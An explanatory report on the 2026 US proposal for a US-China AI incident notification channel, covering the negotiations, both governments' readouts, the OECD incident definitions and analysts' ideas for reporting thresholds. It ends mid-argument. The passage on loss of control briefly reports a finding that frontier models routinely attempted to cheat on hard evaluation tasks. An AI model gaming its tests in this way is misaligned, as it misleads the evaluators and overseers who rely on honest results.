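# The US Proposal That the United States and China Notify Each Other of AI Incidents (September 2026)

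## What the United States proposed in New York, and what led to it

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in New York that the United States had proposed to China a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. An AI incident is, broadly, an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm because it malfunctions, its operators lose control of it or someone misuses it. Neither government has published its own definition. Within a week, both governments announced that they would set up a direct line for such warnings, though Bessent still described it as a plan on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

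The idea of such a line was in circulation at least four months before Bessent announced it. Yao Xu and three colleagues set out the reasoning in Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), which they wrote before the two presidents met that May. They argued that AI systems are so complex and opaque that a government may be unable to tell whether an incident is a technical fault, an accidental escalation or a deliberate attack. The confusion does little damage in calm times, but in a crisis it could lead one side to retaliate for an attack that nobody had ordered. They also cited an analysis from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that recommended working channels for notifying the other side of incidents.

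### The announcement

Bessent spoke late on a Sunday evening in the lobby of JPMorgan Chase's Manhattan headquarters, with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer beside him. They had come from talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, and President Xi Jinping was due at the White House four days later. According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press report from that evening, Bessent called the proposal a "notification mechanism" and said he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". He compared AI to any other cross-border activity and argued that the world's two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency".

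In the remarks reported by the Associated Press, Bessent did not specify which incidents would call for a warning, which office would send it, how quickly, or what the other government could do with it. The Associated Press paraphrased him as saying the mechanism was for incidents that "could affect" national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a narrower class, incidents serious enough to qualify as national security events. A near miss inside a company's laboratory might meet the first description but not the second. Neither wording is firm evidence of the intended threshold, because both are reporters' summaries and "notification mechanism" is the only part of the description in Bessent's own words. Stanciuc added that Bessent presented the idea as a channel for communication and nothing like a treaty.

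Reports of the event carry two dates because New York is twelve hours behind Beijing in September. The Associated Press filed its story at 9:49 p.m. on 20 September, when it was already Monday morning in China. The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) appeared at 9:22 a.m. Korean time on 21 September, and CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) appeared shortly before 9 a.m. Singapore time that day, when it was still the evening of 20 September in New York.

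There is also some confusion over who made the proposal. Fortune ran the Associated Press story under the headline *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), which suggests that the two countries acted together, but in the story itself Matt Sedensky wrote only that the United States had proposed the mechanism. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, told the Associated Press that the mechanism was the "initial outcome" of the talks and a precedent that other countries might follow. There was no such outcome at that point. Stanciuc reported the next morning that the Chinese government had not said whether it accepted the proposal, and that its officials had not described the mechanism at all.

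The four principals were all economic officials. Vice Premier He Lifeng sits on the Politburo, a senior leadership body of the Communist Party, and is China's lead official for economic and trade affairs with the United States, according to China Daily's *China, US hold candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges in S. Korea* (2026). Li Chenggang came with him. China Daily (2025) identified Li as China's international trade representative and a vice minister of commerce. Greer is the US trade representative, and Bessent, a former hedge fund manager, is the US Treasury secretary.

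Bessent's recent work on AI and his role in China policy help explain why he was chosen. In April 2026 he met the chair of the Federal Reserve and the heads of the largest banks to discuss the risks posed by Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic that is highly capable at cyberattacks. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* traces his interest in AI to that episode; payment rails are the systems that move money between banks. Bessent then spent months steering the administration away from its hands-off approach to AI. He helped shape an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models and gave the Treasury a new clearinghouse for cyber threats. He was also already one of the officials leading the administration's work on China. "Bessent and [Greer] are the point guys on China," a senior official said in *Scoop*, an Axios report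 from the week of the talks (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

### Frontier models, open weights and the two leading countries

The AI models that worry both governments are mainly frontier models, the most capable of their time. Most frontier models today are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can write, program computers and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

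The maker of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own machines and sells access over the internet, so it can look for signs of misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, after which anyone can copy them, run the model privately and train away its safeguards. The maker cannot recall those copies. If a criminal group used such a model to attack a bank, the government of the country where the model was built could warn others, but it could not stop the group by ordering the maker to shut the model down.

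The United States and China lead in AI because building frontier models takes many advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and money, and scarce engineers, and hardly any other country has all of these at that scale. Bessent has named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the leading American developers. Chinese companies have done especially well with open models, whose popularity was booming worldwide by July 2026, according to Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026).

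The size of the US lead over China in AI is disputed, and American officials have often brought it up when discussing talks with China. President Donald Trump told Fox News in May that the United States was "leading by a lot", and Bessent called the Chinese "substantially behind us". The Fudan University researchers, drawing on Stanford University's AI Index and on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, put the best US model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. That figure does not measure quite what the officials were describing, because a ranking by votes reflects which answers people prefer and covers only models that people can try. Anthropic, for example, at first offered Mythos only to selected business partners. The 2.7% is therefore good evidence that publicly available models had drawn close by the spring, but weak evidence about models the leading companies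 had not released to the public.

### San Francisco, Geneva and a lapse of two years

The two governments first agreed to talk about AI in November 2023, when President Joe Biden met Xi in San Francisco. Their delegations held one round of talks, in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

The delegations were very different from those in New York. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter analysis, the White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission and the internet regulator. The agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance did not lead the Chinese delegation. Geopolitechs takes this as a sign that China saw the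 talks largely as a way to steady relations with the United States, much as it had once used climate talks, whereas the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. That is an inference from the make-up of the delegations, though the two readouts (each government's published summary of the meeting) fit it reasonably well.

In those readouts, the United States described the discussions as "candid and constructive" and raised the misuse of AI, "including by China". China objected to US restrictions on its AI industry, including controls on chip exports. Both governments agreed that AI brings large benefits and serious risks and needs some form of global governance. China wanted the United Nations at the centre of that governance, but the United States did not endorse this. The talks produced no joint statement, common project or rules.

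It is hard to establish how far they discussed military AI. The Fudan University researchers describe a conversation about AI risks and global governance, conducted along the lines of science diplomacy. Geopolitechs stresses national security, but the topics it lists are safety, misuse and export controls, not weapons. Looking back on Geneva after leaving office, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the spread of AI in civilian and military fields called for further high-level consultations, according to the Fudan researchers. His remark is little evidence of what was on the agenda in 2024. The only public agreement on military AI from that period came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

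The two countries never held a second round. Both accounts connect this with Trump's return to office in January 2025. Geopolitechs describes the new administration as lukewarm about a dialogue on AI safety and says that the real bargaining moved to chips and computing power. The change of president cannot fully explain it, since Biden had eight months left in office after the Geneva round. AI was still on the list of areas where the two countries might cooperate when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025.

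### The Beijing summit of May 2026

By early May 2026 officials were again considering an AI dialogue, this time with Bessent leading the American side. The Fudan University researchers, citing the Wall Street Journal, report that the likely agenda had narrowed to frontier models that unexpectedly fail or escape control, autonomous weapons that behave in unintended ways, and large attacks by terrorists or criminals using open-source models. Citing Reuters, they add that AI had passed to the two countries' trade negotiators, who after many rounds of talks had the most regular and dependable channel between the two governments. That channel probably explains who took part in the New York talks. The researchers expected the move to trade negotiators to pull the dialogue towards export controls, but in September Greer said that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the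 talks.

In public, Bessent focused on the terrorists and criminals. In an interview on 14 May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, he said the two "AI superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to make sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). A non-state actor is a person or group that acts for no government. By then, Mythos had exposed serious flaws in widely used software, which sent banks hurrying to repair their systems. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use it to disrupt markets and the global financial system (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Reuters, 2026).

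CNBC wrote that the two countries had "unveiled" a protocol, but Bessent had described it as something they were going to set up. The protocol of best practices he sketched in May also differed from the notification mechanism he announced in September. A protocol of best practices is meant to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands, and each government could follow it at home without contacting the other. A notification mechanism applies after something has gone wrong, or nearly so, and is useless unless one government tells the other. The two would complement each other, but an agreement on one is not evidence of an agreement on the other.

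In the same interview Bessent said the talks were possible "because we are in the lead". He doubted that the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead. In Lawder's account, Bessent also said the American lead was why China wanted to discuss guardrails, and he expected the United States to write its own best practices and values into the result and then "roll those out to the world". The Star's *Bessent to CNBC* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report on the interview, reports that he also said the government did not want to "stifle innovation".

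This is a claim about Chinese motives from the other party to the negotiation, and Bessent gave no evidence for it beyond the lead itself. The Fudan University researchers report that analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, suspect China enters AI talks to put off technological separation and buy time to catch up. This view agrees with Bessent that China talks because it is behind, but draws the opposite conclusion, that the talks would serve China's interest in closing the gap and the United States should keep up the pressure while they last. A more moderate American position in the same survey is that both governments have reason enough to talk, whoever is ahead, because both would suffer if a criminal network got hold of a powerful model. China had also agreed to talks in 2023, well before Mythos. None of this refutes Bessent, but his remark doesn't show that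 China would lose interest if the gap closed.

Trump was less definite than his Treasury secretary. Asked on Fox News whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, he said "That could be". He then said that guardrails are hard to propose "when we are competing with each other", but added that he wanted some.

On 19 May, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed at the ministry's daily briefing that the two presidents had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI", according to the ministry's English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026). The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026), another Agence France-Presse report, presents this as confirming what Bessent had said earlier, but Guo confirmed only that there would be talks. He did not mention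 a protocol, best practices or non-state actors in his answer. The White House had not formally announced the dialogue when Geopolitechs wrote about the briefing, so for a while China had given the clearest official statement of what the two presidents had agreed.

### From May to September

The dialogue then took four months to arrange, and relations were not especially warm in the meantime. In July Quartz, citing Reuters, reported that the two governments planned to hold their first official AI talks under Trump in September, before Xi's visit. Bessent was to lead for the United States. On 21 July he threatened to sanction Chinese AI companies over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The US government regards this as theft when the copied model is American. "We have the ability to sanction them," Bessent said, as Semafor reported. At the end of the month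 he and Greer spoke with He Lifeng by video for more than an hour. Bessent's written account of the call, in Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026), is about rare earths, farm goods and new boards for trade and investment.

On 16 September, four days before the talks, Bessent gave Axios the statement that comes closest to an American agenda for them. He said the United States remained the leader in AI and was "open to discussions on avoiding shared risks and avoiding bifurcation of our two systems". By bifurcation he presumably meant a split into two separate sets of technology, each with its own models and standards. He also expected the discussions to cover "both open and closed weight models". The inclusion of open models was significant because much of China's standing in AI rests on them, and because they are the kind a criminal group can most easily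 obtain.

Bessent's tone had shifted since May. He still boasted about the American lead, but now added that some dangers threaten both countries. He did not suggest that either should slow down. The administration had flatly rejected the AI industry's calls to pace development, citing the race with China. Curi and Caputo note that the Chinese foreign ministry was also pushing back that week against American companies' calls for a slowdown, and warning against "fear-mongering". Both governments thus came to New York opposed to limits on how fast they could build AI. A promise to pass on warnings is among the few safety measures compatible with that position.

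The Americans had prepared other ideas besides notification. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported earlier in September that they planned to raise cyberattacks directed by AI and the misuse of agentic systems, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to Stanciuc, they also intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Companies often learn of a problem before any government does, so laboratories could exchange information faster than ministries. But the arrangement Bessent described to reporters on 20 September was between the two governments.

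### The Chinese account of the talks

Chinese officials said very little about AI that weekend. *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, has three sentences on the meeting and its economic business and a fourth that reads: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." It does not mention an American proposal. Li Chenggang told reporters that the talks had been "not bad" and confirmed that they had included AI. China Daily's *Beijing, Washington hold candid exchanges during talks on economic and trade issues* (2026) does not mention AI in its headline.

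Xinhua's phrase "candid, in-depth and constructive" reveals little, because the agency had used the same phrase for the meeting between Bessent and He Lifeng in South Korea on 13 May. The brevity is more informative, but it has at least two possible explanations. Chinese negotiators may have had doubts about the proposal. Or, whatever they thought of it, they may have been unwilling to commit themselves just before Xi took up the subject with Trump in person. The agreement that followed within days supports the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

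It was also unclear whether the New York talks were the first round of the dialogue that the presidents had agreed to in May. The talks matched Quartz's July description in that Bessent led them and they took place just before Xi's visit, but they covered tariffs and rare earths as well as AI. Bessent said afterwards that the two sides would meet again but gave no details, The Korea Times reported. According to Stanciuc, the two sides had agreed to hold another meeting on AI but had not yet set a date, place or format.

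## What the two governments agreed, and where it stands

When Bessent described the notification proposal on 20 September, neither president had publicly accepted it. The next morning, Lawrence and Nitzberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump would decide whether to approve it (*Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement*, 2026). If the sources were right, the United States had proposed the idea to China before Trump had endorsed it. Negotiators often test an idea on the other side before their leader commits to it, so the report is not good evidence of a quarrel between Trump and his Treasury secretary.

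### Trump's hesitation

On 24 September, the day he met Xi at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report from November, says he was unwilling to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But he was under pressure at home. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had called for stricter regulation of frontier AI, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued that this would require cooperation with China. Trump had dismissed fears that AI could threaten human existence as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China win the race.

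None of this is an objection to the channel itself, which would not limit what American companies may build or release. Trump had accepted the channel within about a day. It is not publicly known when he decided or whether anyone had to persuade him.

Xi was more forthcoming at the same meeting. He told Trump that the two countries could "continue AI dialogue" and together guard against misuse of the technology. He could say "continue" because China already counted the New York conversations as a round of the dialogue. Earlier that day, He Yadong, a Commerce Ministry spokesman, had called them the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). "First" must mean the first under that mechanism, since the two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024.

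Both governments published accounts of the summit that include a passage on AI. The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), at 11:29 p.m. Washington time on Friday 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) a little under seven hours later. Earlier that Friday, *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), a post by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, had said that the presidents finished "without a formal AI agreement". Whether the two governments' accounts contradict that depends on how much weight one gives the word "formal".

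### The two texts side by side

ChinaTechNews.com reprinted both passages, each three sentences long. AI is the seventh of eight items in the Chinese list, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta.

| | White House fact sheet | Chinese foreign ministry's list |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
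| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Its next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two governments' statements match almost word for word, with the sentences in the same order, whereas the accounts they published after Geneva were very different. The most likely explanation for the close match is that negotiators agreed on the English wording together and each government then adjusted it, though neither has said so. The similarity makes it hard for either government to claim later that the other invented the channel.

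In the American version the dialogue already exists, while in the Chinese version the two sides agree to create it. This difference matters little, because China's Commerce Ministry had announced a first session two days earlier. That session also explains why both texts refer to a "next" exchange for a body they present as new.

The dates differ a little more. The American text has "by November" and the Chinese text has "in November", so a session in October would have satisfied only the American one. Read strictly, "by November" could mean before the month began. On the most generous reading of both texts, the deadline was 30 November.

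The most visible difference is the name. Trump disliked the term "artificial intelligence" and had begun calling the technology "super intelligence", or SI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) both report the White House's statement that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese list has "AI" in all three places where the American text has "SI". Chinese officials have also kept using "AI" in their later English statements, so if Xi did agree, his government has not acted on it.

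The two passages appear to cover the same incidents, because the administration uses "SI" for artificial intelligence in general. Berkowitz, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), understood the fact sheet that way. Researchers, however, ordinarily use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at nearly everything. If SI had that meaning in the fact sheet, the American text would cover only incidents involving such systems, and would exclude a criminal's use of an ordinary model to attack a bank. Officials who draw up working rules for the channel would therefore be wise to write down which term they mean.

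### What both texts leave out

Neither government defined "incident." Bessent had spoken in New York of incidents that affect national security, but both texts omit that limit and refer only to AI (or SI) incidents. Read literally, they could cover anything from a chatbot's bad medical advice to an attack on a power grid. Presumably nobody intends that, but the published wording doesn't help officials decide which incidents to report.

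The agreement also doesn't require either government to notify the other. It commits them only to establishing a channel, so a government that set one up and never used it would still comply with the text. Bessent had used the phrase "notification mechanism", but the agreed term is "communication channel", which doesn't mention notifying. The Chinese side may have asked for the softer term, or the drafters may simply have thought it read better. The public record doesn't show why the wording changed.

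Neither text sets a date for opening the channel, since the November date in both applies only to the dialogue. They also set no time limit for sending a warning after an incident, which could be minutes for a cyberattack in progress and weeks for a fault found in testing. Neither government named the office that would run its side of the channel. The texts provide no way to verify reports, so a government that received a warning would have to trust that it was accurate, and one that received none could not tell whether nothing had happened or the other side had withheld a warning.

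Berkowitz noticed the most important of these gaps within hours. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what kind of notice each side would give. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), called the Chinese statement as a whole "light on details".

Some other items in the Chinese list are firmer than the one on AI. On trade, the two presidents endorse what their negotiators achieved and "give instructions that they be implemented". On military crises, the two armed forces agree to conclude a memorandum of understanding "as soon as possible". The AI item contains no instruction to implement anything and no promise of a further document, but it names a month for the next exchange, which the military item does not.

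In the days that followed, Chinese officials said more about the dialogue than about the channel. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in a briefing on the visit that the presidents had agreed to make good use of the countries' AI dialogue mechanisms and to work together to prevent misuse. Xinhua's account of the briefing, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), does not mention a channel for incidents. On 28 September a journalist asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo replied that China wanted the United Nations to be the main forum and was willing to keep up exchanges with the United States through the dialogue "and other channels", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

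This is weak evidence of reluctance. Wang had a whole state visit to cover, Guo was answering a question about something else, and their ministry had included the channel in its own list.

### What a readout commits a government to

The fact sheet and the Chinese list are readouts, not treaties. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a treaty is a written international agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. In 1994, for example, the International Court of Justice held that meeting minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement because they recorded commitments that the two governments had accepted. Whether a document is binding depends on whether the states meant it to be, which a court would judge from the wording and the circumstances.

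The two governments issued separate statements, hours apart and in slightly different words, and have published no signed text. The sentence on the channel is too vague for either government to breach. If one let the idea lapse, or kept silent about a serious incident, the other could accuse it of bad faith but would have no realistic legal claim.

The commitment is political, but it still matters because both presidents have publicly endorsed the channel and the close match between the texts makes it awkward to disown. Speaking of the summit's results as a whole, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an attempt to make the relationship's stability "more durable and institutionalized". To do that for the channel, officials would first have to write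 the procedures that the readouts lack. They could do so in a non-binding document as well as in a treaty, since a duty officer deciding whether to send a warning needs instructions more than a ratified text.

### Why Bessent still "plans to propose" it

On 3 October, Axios reported that Bessent "plans to propose" a notification process to China. This appears to contradict earlier statements. Bessent had said on 20 September that the United States had already made the proposal, and both governments had announced the agreement a week before the Axios report.

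The September texts provide for a channel between the two governments but not for a notification process, which would set out who must report what, to whom and how soon. Bessent may therefore have been preparing to propose the contents of an arrangement that existed only in outline. I think this is a better explanation than the simplest one, which is that someone reused a phrase from before the summit.

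That fits the gaps in both texts, including the one Berkowitz had pointed out in Axios. It also fits what Bessent said five weeks later, when he still spoke of the channel as something to come. But no official has explained the phrase, and it may just have been a slip.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave his fullest public account of the plan at a gala dinner in New York held by the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American organisation that promotes contact between the two countries. He said that the new dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue.

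Reports of the speech differ slightly on the status of the channel. Reuters, in a story carried by The Straits Times, reported that the two sides "had agreed to establish" a direct line for alerting each other to serious incidents. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), a summary of the text that the Treasury released, lists the channel among the things the two sides expect to do. The two accounts are compatible, because the governments had agreed in September to set up a line but had not yet done so on 10 November.

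The same summary gives details that the September texts lack. The channel would let either nation promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving "its models". If that phrase follows Bessent's wording closely, each government would be responsible for warnings about models made in its own country, which is narrower than a channel for AI incidents in general. The summary is only one government's description, and "promptly" and "serious" would need definitions before anyone could apply them.

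Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Developers and governments use such testing to try to find out whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended computer network. In May he had talked about best practices for keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. The November version starts at an earlier step, finding out whether a model is dangerous.

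Governments could exchange testing methods without showing each other a model or its results, so these methods are among the easier things for rivals to share. Sharing them might also help the channel, because two governments that test for the same dangers would have less trouble agreeing on which failures are serious enough to report. A less cooperative motive is to learn about the other side. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that former American officials valued AI safety talks for the insight they would give into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China could hope to learn the same about the United States, so each side has a reason to send its less revealing methods.

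In the speech, Bessent said, "We should harbor no illusions about the differences between the United States and China," and added that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that the technology "always remains under human control". The readout does not mention the dialogue or the channel. It mentions an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole, but does not connect it with AI. In Shenzhen, the leaders also reached an understanding on military decisions, which is separate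 from the channel.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi both had a strong interest in SI and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

This is thin evidence for an agreement, despite the headline. The words attributed to Trump describe an opinion the two men shared but no specific measure, and Xinhua's readout doesn't mention guardrails. The exact wording is also doubtful. BigGo Finance quotes Trump as saying that China has "limitless demand" for American farm goods, while *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes what is evidently the same remark as "insatiable appetite". BigGo's quotations look as if they were translated out of English and back. The gist is probably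 right, and it would be a modest change from September, when Trump was reluctant to add any guardrails. BigGo also reports that he spoke against strong regulation of SI the same day.

### The position in early December

Both governments had named November for the dialogue's session, but it is not publicly known whether the session took place. No report of one had appeared by early December, and the coverage of Shenzhen gives no date, list of participants or agenda for it.

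A session could have taken place without being announced. The "exchange" promised in the texts is vague enough that either government could say it meant the presidents' conversation on 19 November, or an informal talk between their ministers at the summit. Chinese officials have also been slow to announce such meetings. Ng reports that the two countries' new Board of Trade first met by video on 13 November, and that the Commerce Ministry disclosed the meeting six days later. A few weeks without news of the AI dialogue is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem that no session has been held.

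It is also uncertain whether the channel has opened. In the latest clear statement, on 10 November, Bessent treated it as something still to be built. There is no known announcement that it has opened, no published procedure and no report that either government has sent a warning through it. The two sides could have set up a line in secret, but it is hard to see why they would hide an achievement that both had already advertised.

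The presidents' next chance to take it up is the Group of 20 summit of major economies in mid-December, at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami. It would be their fourth meeting of the year. The September texts make the meeting likely but don't guarantee it. In the Chinese list, the two heads of state "intend to attend" each other's summits. They may have plenty of time to talk, since Patrick, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026), reported in July that the United States had stripped much of the substance from the summit's programme and that sources saw it chiefly as a setting for the two leaders to meet. Neither government is known to have put AI on the agenda for Miami. November is over, and the September texts give no later date for the dialogue and no date at all for the channel.

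## Which incidents would call for a warning

Although neither government has defined an incident, officials have named some of the dangers they would want a warning about.

The broadest danger is a threat to national security, the term Bessent used in New York. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, said the same day that the "key thing" was "avoiding shared risks", according to *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post. Xi talked in Shenzhen about AI that escapes human control, and nine days earlier Bessent had said he expected the two countries to compare ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", The Straits Times reported. Bessent's main worry in May was that criminals or terrorists would use a powerful model for cyberattacks, and analysts usually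 add biological weapons.

None of these is a usable trigger yet. Each government decides what "national security" means, and Xi's official doctrine extends it to culture and the economy. It is also unclear whose security counts. A government has good reason to hide a domestic event that threatens only its own country, and it may struggle to judge how much an event threatens the other country.

Loss of control is hard to use for a different reason, which is that small cases are common. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites a finding by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every such attempt called for a warning, both sides would soon stop reading the warnings.

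The worry about non-state actors is about who might cause an incident, which doesn't settle what kind of incident would call for a warning. A gang that uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails is a non-state actor misusing AI, but nobody wants to alert a vice premier about that. Investigators also often don't learn who was responsible until well after a warning would have been useful.

### The OECD's definitions

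The nearest thing to a shared international vocabulary for AI incidents comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies that includes the United States but not China. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out five definitions, drawing on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. Two of the four co-chairs of the expert group behind the work came from the US government, so American officials at least should find the terms familiar.

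| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI incident | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm: to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment |
| Serious AI incident | The harm is a death or serious damage to health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
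| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope |
| AI hazard | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |

The main distinction is between events that have caused harm and events that could cause it. Perset and Aranda class a near miss as a hazard, not an incident. The September texts mention only "incidents", so a government that followed the OECD's usage could leave every near miss unreported and still comply with the agreement. That would exclude many of the events for which an early warning is most useful.

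In other respects the definition of an incident is far too broad for a direct line between governments. It covers copyright infringement in model training and damage to a company's reputation. In October, China's Kimi model was alleged to have passed sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and the definition might cover that too if it broke a law protecting people's rights.

The definition of a serious incident is closer to what Bessent described, but the word "irreversible" excludes some major infrastructure failures. If an AI system blacked out a city for three days and engineers then restored the power, the blackout would not count as a serious infrastructure incident, though it might count as serious harm to a community. Perset and Aranda also accept that each jurisdiction may define seriousness differently. That is sensible for countries writing their own laws, but two rivals need to know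 that they mean the same thing by "serious".

### What analysts have proposed for the two governments

Few people have tried to say what the United States and China in particular should report to each other. The most specific idea comes from the industry analyst Paul Triolo (discussed in MacCarthy and Schonander, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Brookings commentary, July 2026). He thought the dialogue could set up a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines around five subjects: cyber operations that use AI, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft, and use by third parties or non-state actors.

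MacCarthy and Schonander thought this was too much to hope for in the next phase of the talks. They wanted technical experts to meet regularly and compare how they assess a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. Red lines might follow once the two sides had built some trust. They also suggested that each side might commit to contacting the other between meetings when "an extraordinary or urgent development takes place".

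Triolo lists subjects but sets no threshold, so "around" cyber operations could mean anything from a probe of one company's network to an attack on a power grid. MacCarthy and Schonander set only a loose threshold, that a development be extraordinary or urgent. Combining the two, so that a warning is called for when there is an extraordinary or urgent development in one of the five subjects, would improve on the September texts but still leave a good deal to the judgment of whoever was on duty.

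The Trump administration may be more willing to accept a short rule than a long list of reportable events. After the September summit, Kratsios wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). He was not writing about which incidents should prompt a warning, so this is an inference from his broader view.

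### Four possible tests

A rule could require a warning based on what caused an event, how much harm it did, whether its effects crossed a border, or whether the other side might mistake it for an attack. The same event can call for a warning under one of these criteria but not under another.

An incident might be an accident, misuse by a person or group, or a deliberate act of state. Governments don't announce their own covert operations, so in practice a rule based on cause would cover accidents and misuse. Each warning would then carry an assurance that the government had not ordered what happened. But the cause may take days or weeks to establish, which would delay the warning. Bessent's November description, in which each country would warn of serious incidents involving "its models", avoids part of this delay because it depends on where a model came from. But if a gang in a third country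 carried out an attack with a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, China would have to give the warning, and its officials might know nothing about the attack.

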